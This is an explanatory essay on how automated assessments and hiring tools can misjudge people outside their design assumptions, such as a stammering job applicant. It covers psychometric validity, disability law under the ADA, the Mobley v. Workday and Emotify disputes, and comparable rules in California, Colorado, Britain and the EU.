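# How automated assessments should handle people they were not designed for

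## What an assessment assumes about the person it measures

Automated assessment is the use of software to judge people by what they write, say or do. For example, a school marks a reading test by computer, a licensing board uses software to score recorded speech, and an employer has software sort several thousand résumés before anyone reads one. Software that scores, ranks or flags a person is an automated evaluator, whether it uses a simple answer key or a large language model.

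The people who build an automated assessment make assumptions about who will take it, such as that they can see the screen, speak at an ordinary pace, and have held jobs with familiar titles. Most people fit these assumptions well enough. When someone does not, the score may reflect the mismatch instead of the person's ability, and no one can tell which from the score alone.

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits, dealt with this problem long before computers marked tests. Its main professional reference in the United States is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint work of the country's associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). Cook and Pitoniak's handbook, *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition* (Oxford University Press, 2026), gives a fuller academic treatment.

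The current edition of the Standards dates from 2014, and its revision is unfinished. In 2023, AERA and its partners surveyed their members, who raised fairness and artificial intelligence among other themes. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) lists the people chosen to revise it. The committee was still collecting comments in April 2026. NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists a session on the foundations chapters for 10 April, and AERA announced another on the chapters about workplace, psychological and educational testing. The previous committee took six years, from 2008 to 2014. For now, anyone building an evaluator works from a text that covers automated scoring of open-ended answers but predates the use of language models as judges.

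### A score is an inference

Nobody observes an ability directly. A test yields behaviour, such as ticked boxes or two minutes of speech, from which someone infers an underlying ability or trait, called the construct. *Validity*, the opening chapter of the 2014 Standards, gives mathematics achievement, depression and self-esteem as examples. Because the score is a conclusion, only a particular interpretation of it for a particular use can be valid or invalid, so the chapter rejects the phrase "the validity of the test". Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, likewise treated validation as a scientific inquiry into what scores mean.

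In practice this means splitting an interpretation into separate claims and finding support for each. Take a mathematics test that decides who may enter an advanced course. Its users must believe that the course requires certain skills, that the test covers them, that high scorers will do better in the course, and that the scores do not depend too heavily on something else, such as writing ability. A claim of this last kind is a design assumption, which is something that must be true of a person for the score to mean what the test's makers say it means. Good evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence on another. The chapter applies this to hiring, where a strong statistical link between test scores and job performance is ordinarily not enough to justify using the test.

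When a design assumption fails, the result is usually construct-irrelevant variance, or differences in scores caused by something other than what the assessment is meant to measure. For example, word problems can make a mathematics test partly a test of reading ability. A marker who is supposed to judge an essay's content can give it a higher grade because the handwriting is neat.

Classical test theory, the oldest model in psychometrics, helps to show why this differs from bad luck on the day. It writes a score as X = T + E, where X is the observed score, T the "true score" and E random error. The name "true score" is misleading, because T is the average a person would reach over endless repetitions of the same test in the same conditions, and so includes the effect of anything that lowers her marks every time. T could be split further into C + B, where C is the part due to the construct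 and B is the steady contribution of everything else. If a person with low vision takes a test in small print on Monday and again on Thursday, she loses about as many marks each time. The two scores agree and the reliability statistics are good, but both scores are too low. According to Lovett (2025), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, a training module for people who work with tests, errors that stem from a disability typically make scores too low.

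Lovett separates the skills a test is meant to measure from access skills, which a person needs to take the test at all. In his example, an exam in a psychometrics course measures whether students can calculate a confidence interval around a score. The access skills include seeing the questions, paying attention for the whole session, filling in small circles without crossing the line, and recalling the material within the time limit. These demands come from how someone chose to run the exam, and that person could have run it differently.

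An accommodation changes how a person is assessed to remove a barrier, without changing the construct. For example, a student with a severe visual impairment might have a history exam read aloud to her, or a law graduate whose brain injury affects his motor control might type his bar exam on a laptop. A modification changes the construct, so the score no longer means the same thing. Reading the text aloud would be a modification in a test of whether children can decode print. Barbara Plake, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2014 edition, wrote in her part of a briefing, *Essential Guidance and Key Developments in a New Era of Testing* (2014), that accommodated scores are comparable with ordinary ones but modified scores may not be. Lovett accepts the distinction in theory but finds that in practice people often do not know whether a given change is an accommodation or a modification.

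### One interview answer, from question to score

Suppose an employer is hiring for a customer-support desk, and one applicant, Ruth, has a stammer. The employer uses recorded video interviews that are meant to measure how well applicants can deal with difficult customers.

A question appears on Ruth's screen: "Describe a time when you calmed an angry customer." She has thirty seconds to think and two minutes to talk. This step already assumes that she can read the question, recognise that it calls for a short story with a good outcome, draw on a job that gave her such a story, and tell it to a camera with no listener nodding along.

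The next step, the recording, assumes that two minutes of audio and video can hold everything relevant an applicant has to offer. At 140 words a minute, an applicant can fit 280 words into that time, while Ruth, at 80 words a minute, can fit 160.

Speech-recognition software then transcribes the sound, on the assumption that Ruth's speech resembles the speech its developers trained it on. It may transcribe a repeated syllable as a wrong word or register a long block as the end of her answer. Any later step that uses only the transcript treats these errors as things Ruth said.

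The program extracts features from the transcript and the recording. Features are measurable properties such as words per minute, the share of silence, how close the text is to answers that human raters liked, and perhaps the direction of Ruth's gaze. The assessment assumes that a feature means the same thing in everyone. A pause may well indicate uncertainty in most applicants, but Ruth pauses because she has a stammer.

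The program compares these numbers with those of past candidates or present staff, which assumes that people like Ruth were among them. The Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* warns that when a tool looks for applicants who resemble an employer's successful employees, that group may include no disabled people, because employers have historically shut them out of many jobs.

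Last, the program combines the features into a score. Suppose the score is 50 plus ten times the weighted sum of content (0.5), pace (0.3) and gaze (0.2), each measured in standard deviations from the average of past candidates. Ruth's content is one standard deviation above average and her gaze is average. Past candidates spoke at an average of 140 words a minute, with a standard deviation of 20, so Ruth's pace of 80 words a minute is three standard deviations below average.

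Ruth's score = 50 + 10 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × (−3) + 0.2 × 0) = 46

With the same content at an average pace she would have scored 55, so if the employer calls back everyone above 50, she misses out because of her stammer. The weights are made up, and real systems are more complicated, but if anything the example understates the effect of her stammer, because it assumes that neither the time limit nor the transcript lowered her content score. This step also assumes that pace should count, with that weight, for every applicant. Whether it should depends on what the support desk job requires, and the employer can't settle that with data on past candidates. The Department of Justice gives a similar example, in which a county government's facial and voice analysis may screen out qualified applicants who are autistic or have speech impairments.

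### The main kinds of automated evaluator

Most other evaluators go through some version of the same steps, though they start from different evidence.

| Kind | What it takes in | How it reaches a result | A typical design assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-marked test | Chosen or short answers | Checks answers against a key, then totals them or fits a statistical model | The person can work the format, so a wrong answer means missing knowledge |
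| Essay or speech scorer | Written text or recorded speech | Weights measurable features so that the result matches human marks | A feature means the same thing in every writer or speaker |
| Video interview system | Transcript, and in some products voice and face | Compares the applicant with earlier applicants or staff | Manner reflects traits in the usual way |
| Résumé screener | Job titles, dates, keywords | Searches for terms or ranks by likeness to a profile | A capable person has a conventional work record |
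| Exam monitoring | Webcam, microphone, activity on the computer | Flags departures from expected behaviour | An honest person sits still, looks at the screen and stays quiet |
| Language model as judge | Almost any text, with instructions and marking criteria | Generates a mark, a ranking or a written verdict | The criteria and the model's training cover answers like this one |

Some computer-marked tests are adaptive, which means the software picks harder or easier questions as the test goes on. This adjusts the test to a person's level and to little else. Rodriguez and Thurlow (2025) point out in *Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups*, a chapter of the new *Educational Measurement*, that the questions still come from a stock with a fixed range of formats. When a person cannot use the format, the software gives her easier questions that she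 cannot use either.

Developers usually fit essay and speech scorers to marks from human raters, so whatever influenced those raters can end up in the software. Such scorers can also miss part of the skill they are meant to measure, which the 2014 Standards call construct underrepresentation. For example, software can measure sentence length more easily than the quality of an argument. Both problems can occur in the same scorer.

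Unlike the other assessments, exam monitoring produces a suspicion of cheating rather than an estimate of ability, but it can still lead to a person losing her result. Language models used as judges are harder to inspect than Ruth's interview scorer, which had a list of features and weights that an auditor could in principle read. A language model has no such list, so auditors discover its design assumptions mainly through experiments, such as changing one detail of an answer and seeing whether the mark changes. Buyers of older products may be little better off if the vendor keeps the formula secret. NCME's *Testing Standards* describes the tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate them as a major technology issue in the 2014 revision.

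### Who falls outside the assumptions

Disabled people are the obvious case, including many whose disability an interviewer would never notice. Neurodivergent people, whose attention, learning or communication differs from the majority's, as in autism, ADHD or dyslexia, may fully understand a question but answer it in an unexpected form. People working in a second language have to work harder than others to read or speak. The *Validity* chapter mentions employment tests whose vocabulary is harder than the job requires. Other examples are people with unusual careers, such as an applicant who spent nine years caring for a parent or an army logistics sergeant whose job title matches no keyword.

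When a test suits someone poorly, Rodriguez and Thurlow attribute the problem to the test's design and the unforeseen ways it interacts with the person taking it, rather than to the person being difficult. Their chapter covers only education, but the point applies to employment tests too. For example, a blind applicant may meet every assumption behind a telephone interview and almost none behind a game in which players click on coloured shapes.

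Designing for these groups is hard because they are small. Rodriguez and Thurlow cite a census figure of 13.6 percent for people with disabilities in the United States, but nobody can design for "disability" in general. The Department of Justice observes that a tool built to be fair to blind applicants may still discriminate against applicants with autism or epilepsy. If a condition affects one applicant in a hundred, 50 of 5,000 past applicants have it. If the employer hired one applicant in twenty, two or three of those 50 are on the staff that the software uses for comparison. Overall accuracy will not reveal a problem either, because a screener that is right 95 percent of the time for everyone else and 50 percent of the time for this group is still right 94.55 percent of the time overall.

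People within each group also differ. Students who take the alternate assessments reserved for those with the most significant cognitive disabilities tend to have one of a few diagnoses, but Rodriguez and Thurlow report that these students vary widely. People who stammer do so in different ways, so an average across fifty of them may not describe any of them.

Often nobody knows who these people are. US law restricts what an employer may ask about disability, and an applicant who fears that disclosing one will count against her has good reason to keep quiet. She may not know that she has anything to disclose. Ruth cannot tell that her stammer matters unless the employer explains that software will measure her speaking pace. This is one reason the Department of Justice suggests that employers tell applicants what technology is in use and how it will evaluate them.

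School records are fuller but hardly neutral. Lovett reproduces *New York Times* figures from 2019 showing that 5.8 percent of students in the top 1 percent of schools by income had a formal accommodation plan under Section 504, a federal disability provision, compared with 1.5 percent in the bottom 1 percent. Rodriguez and Thurlow report that the share of students with disabilities who were assigned accommodations for statewide tests ranged from 0.7 to 89.9 percent across states, grades and subjects. Need is unlikely to vary that much. A developer who treats such records as a list of the people who need something different will miss many of them, probably the poorer ones.

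### What standardisation is for

The traditional safeguard against unfair assessment is to treat everyone alike. Standardisation means using the same material, conditions and scoring rules for all, and Sireci's *Standardization and UNDERSTANDardization in Educational Assessment* (2020) describes its purpose as a level playing field. Without it, one teacher may explain the instructions while another does not, and their students may approach the test differently. Bellwether's *Demystifying Statewide Standardized Assessments* (2023) points out that nobody can then be as sure that a score reflects knowledge. Fixed rules also leave less room for examiners to favour particular students, and they help make scores comparable. Center for Assessment's *Comparability Isn’t All or Nothing* (2025) traces the interest in comparability to a wish to understand how students perform across different settings.

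The same procedure gives scores with the same meaning only if demands unrelated to what is being tested affect everyone equally. Suppose two students each know the answers to 80 percent of the questions on a 50-question history test, printed in small type. One finishes and scores 40. The other has low vision, gets through 30 questions before time runs out, and scores 24. They know the material equally well, so the 16-point gap comes from the small type and the time limit. Large print and more time for the second student would make their scores comparable, even though the two would no longer be tested in the same way. The 2014 Standards, as Rodriguez and Thurlow quote them, define a fair test by its results. Such a test reflects the same construct in everyone, and its scores have "the same meaning for all individuals in the intended population".

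Researchers disagree about how far to go in this direction. Bennett, in *Personalizing Assessment*, observes that the case for standardisation rests on "putatively equivalent experiences" and that his field accepted it almost without question until fairly recently. He argues for fitting assessments to the person, but concedes that the ways of doing so raise serious issues. Lovett wants standardisation to remain the default unless there is specific evidence of need. He argues that an ill-chosen accommodation adds construct-irrelevant variance of its own, and that a score earned with support may poorly predict performance where that support is missing. Neither position justifies refusing the history student her large print. The hard cases are those where nobody has established whether a demand, most commonly speed, is part of the construct.

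Software makes uniform treatment easy and nearly perfect, but it also removes the examiner who might have noticed that a candidate was struggling with the mouse and stopped the clock. In their work on tests across languages and cultures, Ercikan, Por and Guo consider whether tests measure the same construct separately from whether the tests and testing conditions are equivalent. That distinction is useful here because an employer can be certain that Ruth and the applicant before her had the same question, two minutes and formula, and still have no evidence that the two scores measured the same thing.

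## What the law requires of tests and selection tools

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which Congress passed in 1990, counts some tests as discrimination even when the employer gives every applicant the same question, time limit and formula. Its main rules for employers are in the U.S. Code's *§ 12112. Discrimination*, and several of them apply closely to Ruth's interview.

The rules protect a "qualified individual", meaning someone who can do the essential work of the job with or without an accommodation. They cover application procedures, hiring and dismissal, as well as discrimination that an employer brings about through a contract with another organisation. The Department of Justice points out that an employer can therefore break the law by using another company's discriminatory tool.

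### What employers owe a disabled applicant

The most important rule for automated evaluators bars an employer from choosing staff by any test or standard that would "screen out or tend to screen out" a disabled individual, or disabled people as a class, unless the employer shows that the criterion is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. Ruth missed her callback because of her speaking pace, so the employer would have to justify using speaking pace as a criterion for this support desk job. Figures showing that fast talkers do well in telephone sales would be weak support.

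Under a separate section of the U.S. Code on defences, the employer must also show that no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem. Suppose the desk does need staff who can handle eight calls an hour. If Ruth could reach eight by sending customers the routine details in writing, the employer could not rely on that requirement to reject her.

A second rule requires an employer to choose and run its tests "in the most effective manner" to ensure that, when an applicant has impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills, the results reflect whatever the test purports to measure and not the impairment. This comes close to a legal ban on one kind of construct-irrelevant variance. The rule exempts tests that purport to measure those skills, but an employer that later claimed its interview had been a test of fluent speech would have to defend fluent speech as a requirement of the job under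 the screen-out rule.

The provision covers only sensory, manual and speaking skills. A stammer, blindness or a tremor clearly qualifies, but an applicant with ADHD who loses track of a long question may have to rely on the other rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA against private employers, reads the provision fairly generously. For example, according to the interpretive guidance to its regulations, an employer should give an oral test to an applicant with dyslexia who tells the employer that he cannot read a written one.

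The third duty is to make reasonable accommodations to an applicant's "known physical or mental limitations" unless doing so would cause undue hardship. The Act defines undue hardship as significant difficulty or expense, which depends partly on the employer's size and resources. Giving Ruth four minutes of recording time instead of two would cause little difficulty or expense for a company that can afford interview software. The employer also may not reject her because she would need the extra time. The Department of Justice gives the example of an online interview program that does not work with a blind applicant's screen reader. In that case, the employer must offer an accessible version or some other accommodation. The Department expects the employer and applicant to work out informally what is needed, and it tells employers to make sure that asking does not hurt the applicant's chances.

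Because the duty to accommodate applies to "known" limitations, an employer generally does not have to accommodate one that nobody has told it about. If Ruth keeps quiet about her stammer, she weakens any claim that the employer failed to accommodate her. The screen-out rule does not include the word "known", so on the text of the statute, an employer can screen Ruth out unlawfully without ever learning that she stammers. Employers normally would not know about a stammer when software rejects people before anyone has met them.

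The fourth rule limits medical examinations and questions about disability. Before making a job offer, an employer may not conduct a medical examination or ask whether an applicant has a disability or how severe it is, but it may ask whether she can perform the tasks of the job. After an offer, it may require an examination if every new employee takes one and the employer keeps the results in separate, confidential files. Once someone is on the staff, the employer may require an examination or ask about a disability only if doing so is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

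This protects applicants, but it also prevents an employer from asking 5,000 applicants for their diagnoses to find out whether its software works for them. The EEOC has long allowed employers to describe each stage of the hiring process and ask whether anyone needs an accommodation for it, so they can learn what applicants need without asking for a diagnosis.

### Admission and licensing examinations

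Most examinations for university entrance, professional licences and trade certificates fall outside the employment rules. A Justice Department regulation, 28 CFR 36.309, requires private organisations that offer these examinations to select and administer them so as to "best ensure" that the results reflect a disabled candidate's aptitude or achievement rather than impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills. The same exception applies when an examination is meant to measure those skills.

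The "best ensure" standard is stricter than a "reasonable" one. In *Enyart v. National Conference of Bar Examiners* (2011), a legally blind law graduate wanted to take parts of the bar examination on a computer with software that magnified the text and read it aloud. The examiners offered other aids, including a human reader and large print. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an order giving her the software, because the other aids would have caused her eye strain and nausea or would not have let her follow the text properly. Offering some accommodation may therefore not be enough to meet an examination board's obligations.

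The board may refuse an aid that would fundamentally alter what the examination measures or impose an undue burden. The first ground is the legal counterpart of the distinction between an accommodation and a modification. Under the regulation, a board may ask only for documents that are reasonable and limited to the need in question. It must also give considerable weight to accommodations the candidate has had in similar settings, and answer requests in good time. Candidates and boards have also disputed the flagging of scores earned with accommodations.

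The regulation does not exempt automated marking. A licensing board that replaces human raters with speech-scoring software must still ensure that a candidate's result reflects her knowledge and not her stammer. It can hardly do that without finding out how the software scores stammered speech.

### Why one applicant can be enough

A different statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, covers racial and sex discrimination in employment. An employer can violate it through disparate impact, which means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without adequate justification. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, traces the idea to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court described such practices as "built-in headwinds".

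Someone who brings a disparate-impact claim has to show a difference between groups, normally with statistics. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and other agencies adopted in 1978, offer a rule of thumb. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact.

This approach might not detect a disadvantage to applicants like Ruth, who stammer. Suppose 50 of an employer's 5,000 applicants stammer, and it calls back two of them, or 4 percent, against 10 percent of everyone else. The ratio is 0.4, well under four-fifths. But if people who stammer had the same 10 percent chance as the rest, two or fewer of the 50 would still be called back about 11 percent of the time, so a statistician could not rule out chance. An employer with 500 applicants would have about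 five who stammer, too few to prove much. The calculation also requires someone to know which applicants stammer.

The ADA's screen-out rule applies to "an individual" as well as to a class, so Ruth can rely on her own score instead of group figures. She missed the cut-off but would have cleared it at an average pace, which shows how the disputed criterion affected her, regardless of how many other applicants stammer. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, accepted in *Gonzales v. City of New Braunfels* (1999) that an ADA plaintiff may show an adverse effect on himself instead of on a whole group, though the police officer who brought that case lost. Plaintiffs can also bring group claims, since the Supreme Court confirmed in *Raytheon v. Hernandez* (2003) that the ADA allows claims of disparate impact.

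One drawback of an individual claim is that the plaintiff has to show how the tool harmed her. Ruth has to show that pace counted and that her stammer slowed her down, whereas a plaintiff with statistics can sometimes show that a tool harms a group without knowing how. The vendor holds the weights, so Ruth would usually see them only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over evidence. To get that far, she must already have alleged something specific enough to survive a motion to dismiss.

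The employer cannot answer her with averages alone. A study of a thousand employees may find that quicker speakers perform better on average, but that may still be wrong about someone whose pace has nothing to do with how well she thinks or listens. The employer has to justify the criterion as it used it and also address accommodation.

### What has happened to federal guidance

The EEOC applied these rules to software in May 2022, in a technical assistance document on using algorithms or AI to assess applicants and staff. It described three common ways for an employer to break the law: failing to accommodate an applicant, screening out someone who could do the job, and using a tool that makes unlawful medical inquiries. It also cautioned employers about vendors who advertise their products as "bias-free", which usually means that the vendor compared results by race or sex, not by disability.

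The EEOC removed the document from its website in January 2025, shortly after the change of administration. The Justice Department's parallel guidance, the same page that warns employers about facial and voice analysis, was still online in July 2026 and still referred readers to the removed EEOC document. It advises employers to examine their hiring technologies before use and regularly afterward, while they are in use. It also states that it is not binding and that the department may withdraw it at any time.

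A larger change came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued an opinion on disparate impact. According to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the office found that the EEOC's guidelines under Title VII pressured employers to discriminate by race, because an employer worried about unequal results would start to hire by race. The opinion also sets out a lighter burden for employers, who would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. Plaintiffs would have to prove that the specific practice caused the unequal outcome and identify an equally effective alternative with less unequal results.

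Felhaber Larson's *U.S. Department of Justice “Declares” EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Framework Unconstitutional* names the 1978 Uniform Guidelines as one of the targets of the Justice Department's opinion. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind its guidelines to the White House for review.

Burrows rejects the opinion's reasoning. She argues that Title VII prohibits only unjustified disparate impact, protects people of every race and sex equally, and lets employers use job-related requirements when no less discriminatory alternative exists. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* makes the narrower point that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a new statute. Private plaintiffs and the states can still bring disparate-impact claims, as National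 Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) also notes.

The direct effect on disability claims is small. The screen-out rule is in the text of the ADA, so an agency cannot repeal it by deleting an explanation of it. The department's announcement concerns Title VII and does not mention disability. The Uniform Guidelines exclude disability discrimination from their scope, so withdrawing them would not remove anything Ruth could have used.

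The constitutional argument would also be hard to apply to disability. Courts are deeply suspicious of almost any use of race in hiring, so pressure to hire by race raises a constitutional problem. They do not view disability this way, and the ADA openly requires employers to treat some disabled applicants differently by accommodating them.

There are two indirect effects, though. Title VII and the ADA both use the phrase "consistent with business necessity", so if courts accepted the opinion's looser reading of it under Title VII, employers would soon cite those decisions in disability cases. The more immediate effect is on who enforces the law. An applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing a private employer under the ADA, but she can sue without the agency's support. Because the agency is less interested in automated hiring, private lawyers and state officials do more of the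 enforcement, and they started both of the main disputes of 2026.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. He says he applied for more than 100 positions at companies that used Workday and got none of them. Because the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, he inferred that software had made them.

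The first major question was whether Mobley could sue the vendor, Workday, at all. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let most of the case continue. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains that she did so because Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. The EEOC had supported him, relying in part on guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

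The disability claim that has drawn the most attention belongs to another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. Judge Lin initially dismissed it in March 2026 because the plaintiffs had made "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated on the basis of physical disability, according to HR Dive (2026), a trade publication. Ruth would face the same difficulty as Hughes, who knew her diagnosis and knew that employers had rejected her, but had not described anything that connected the two.

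The amended complaint alleges that hiring algorithms can detect signs of illness in an applicant's record, such as medical leave, interruptions in employment or a pattern that suggests treatment and recovery, and can reject people because of them. Lawyers call such a sign a proxy because it stands in for a trait that the software has no direct data on. For example, a résumé screener that deducts points for a nine-month gap would penalise someone who spent those months in chemotherapy, even if its developers had removed every mention of health from the data.

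On 22 June 2026 the judge let this claim proceed. Workday had objected that the court had not authorised the addition of the proxy theory, but the judge found that it fell within the permission she had given, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, featuring the same three lawyers, adds that Workday did not challenge whether the allegations were sufficient. No court has yet found that Workday's tools use medical leave as a proxy for illness, or ruled on a dispute over whether the complaint describes this well enough.

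The order's other main holding, which may matter more to vendors, concerns the plaintiffs' claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the statute should not cover people who lived and applied for jobs outside California. Judge Lin disagreed because the complaint alleged that Workday designed, ran and controlled its tools from its California headquarters. She relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), a case about health questions asked of job applicants, in which the California Supreme Court held that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own actions. Maatman and colleagues report that she dismissed a new race claim and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same procedures on its own staff.

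Workday denies the allegations. It told HR Dive that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that customers keep full control, and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This does not fully answer the proxy claim, because a program can ignore disability itself and still count an unbroken work history as a qualification. The plaintiffs have yet to prove that Workday's tools do this.

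The case has since turned to whether the applicants may sue as a group. In May 2025 the judge provisionally approved a collective action on the age claim, a shared lawsuit that people can opt in to, and more than 15,000 have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to undo that approval and to refuse wider classes that would cover race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the great majority of those who opted in, because each employer decides whether to switch the features on. Workday also says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

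These are one side's arguments, but they show what an individual claim would need. A rejected applicant may not be able to tell whether software scored her, let alone which part of her record lowered her score. This would be easy to settle if the employer had told each applicant which features were active and had kept the scores.

Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, but a careful and consistent reading may still persuade them. In the March 2026 ruling, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute gave job applicants no disparate-impact claim, partly because she found the EEOC's long-standing interpretation persuasive. A plaintiff in a disability case can still repeat the reasoning of the deleted 2022 document, though it will carry less weight now that the EEOC no longer supports it.

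### Emotify and the line between a test and a medical examination

On 6 October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) and its Northern California branch asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring assessments. Their complaint centres on Emotify, a test of "emotional intelligence" in which applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. The ACLU alleges that the test closely mirrors clinical tests for autism and related conditions, and that it may screen out qualified people who have them. These remain allegations, and the ACLU's announcement includes no response from Criteria.

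The ACLU made a related argument in an earlier complaint, which Legal Dive describes. The ACLU alleged that a personality test sold by Aon measured traits that overlap with the diagnostic criteria for autism.

The Emotify complaint combines two legal theories with different consequences. One is that the test screens out applicants with disabilities. If an autistic applicant is rejected because of a low Emotify score, the employer can still try to show that reading faces is necessary for the work. A support desk that deals with customers by video might be able to argue this, but one that deals with them by telephone would struggle to.

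The other theory is that Emotify is a medical examination or a disability-related inquiry. The ADA bans both before a job offer, with no exception for business necessity. If the theory is right, the employer should not have given the applicant the test before offering her the job, even if the skill was relevant and she passed.

*Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, decided in 2005 by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, is the leading case on when a psychological test becomes a medical one. Rent-A-Center required employees who wanted promotion to take tests that included questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that clinicians use to help diagnose mental illness. The company said that it used the answers only to learn about work-related personality traits, that no psychologist interpreted them, and that it scored them for vocational use. The court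 still held that the MMPI was a medical examination. It reasoned that the test was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness, and that using it would hurt the prospects of people with a mental disability whatever the company meant to learn.

The court drew on a list of EEOC factors, including whether a health professional gives or interprets the test, whether its purpose is to reveal an impairment, whether it measures performance of a task or the body's response to it, and whether people normally take it in a medical setting. One factor can be enough. A typing test is clearly permitted, and so, in the EEOC's view, are tests that measure only such things as honesty, tastes and habits.

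Emotify is a harder case than the MMPI. Rent-A-Center used an actual clinical instrument, while the ACLU alleges that Emotify closely resembles one. Criteria markets Emotify as a measure of an ability, and nobody has shown that its designers wanted to detect autism. But the *Karraker* court gave little weight to the employer's declared purpose, and if a test requires nearly the same responses as a diagnostic one, its results may reveal nearly the same thing. The most helpful evidence would be a comparison of Emotify's questions with those of the clinical test, and data on how well Emotify scores predict an autism diagnosis. A weak relationship would undermine the medical-examination theory, though a few autistic applicants might still have a good screen-out claim.

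The dispute also matters for automated evaluators, because software can collect information that reveals a person's health without asking about it. A game that records reaction times or a program that tracks eye movements may gather data that a neurologist would find useful. An employer that buys such a product should find out what the measurements could disclose, even if it receives only a single score.

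### How other legal systems compare

California, Colorado, Great Britain and the European Union deal with the same problem through different combinations of discrimination law and rules for technology.

| Law | Can one person claim without group figures? | Health questions before a job offer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA (United States) | Yes | Not allowed, though the employer may ask about ability to do the job | In force, with less federal guidance than in 2024 |
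| California's employment discrimination law | Yes | Similar to the ADA | In force, with rules on automated systems since October 2025 |
| Colorado's AI law of 2024 | No, because it leaves enforcement to the state attorney general | Not its subject | Due in June 2026 when HR Dive reported in March; employers should check for later changes |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Yes | Not allowed, with exceptions that include arranging adjustments | In force |
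| EU AI Act | Regulates makers and users of AI; discrimination claims rest on other law | Not its subject | Ban on emotion recognition at work in force; main duties for hiring tools originally due in August 2026, with a delay proposed |

California's rules come closest to addressing the problems in the Workday and Emotify disputes. The state's Civil Rights Council amended its employment regulations, effective 1 October 2025, to explain how existing discrimination law applies to automated-decision systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, which gives someone like Ruth a better chance of finding out what the software measured. A court judging a claim may consider whether, and how well, the employer tested its system for bias.

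The regulations also state that a tool that measures reaction time or analyses facial expressions may disadvantage disabled people, and that the employer may need to offer an accommodation. They extend the limits on medical inquiries to tests, puzzles and games that are likely to elicit information about a disability. Under that wording, the ACLU would have less need to show what Emotify's designers intended than under *Karraker*.

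From 1 January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require businesses of a certain size to notify people before using automated technology that wholly or largely replaces human judgement in hiring and other significant decisions. People will also have the right to learn how the technology reached a decision about them.

Colorado instead passed a statute specifically for AI. It requires employers that use high-risk systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination, so a regulator would look at what the employer did to prevent harm as well as the harm. The legislature had already postponed the start date from February to June 2026, and an employer should confirm the current text and date before relying on either. Ordinary discrimination law applies in the meantime. Public Justice's *Complaint Filed Against Intuit and HireVue Over Biased AI Hiring Technology* (2025)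 describes how civil rights groups used the state's older anti-discrimination statute in their complaint about the two companies.

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 has no special rules for software and may not need many. An employer must make reasonable adjustments when one of its practices puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage compared with people who are not disabled. "Substantial" means only more than minor or trivial. The employer must also justify treating someone unfavourably because of something that arises from a disability, and a low score for speaking slowly because of a stammer would probably be an example. Neither claim requires statistics about other people who stammer. In *Government Legal Service v Brookes*, the applicant won both claims over a multiple-choice test.

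British law depends more on what the employer knew. The employer has a defence to both claims if it did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. That leaves an applicant who has not disclosed anything with a claim of indirect discrimination. This claim has no such defence, but she must show that the practice puts people who share her disability at a disadvantage as a group. The ADA's screen-out rule does not require her to show this. However, the British Act expressly allows an employer to ask about health before making an offer, to find out whether an applicant needs adjustments to the assessment.

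The European Union's AI Act works more like product safety law. Its high-risk category includes systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, mark students or monitor exams for cheating. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, meet accessibility requirements and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. Organisations that use the systems must, among other duties, assign competent people to oversee them.

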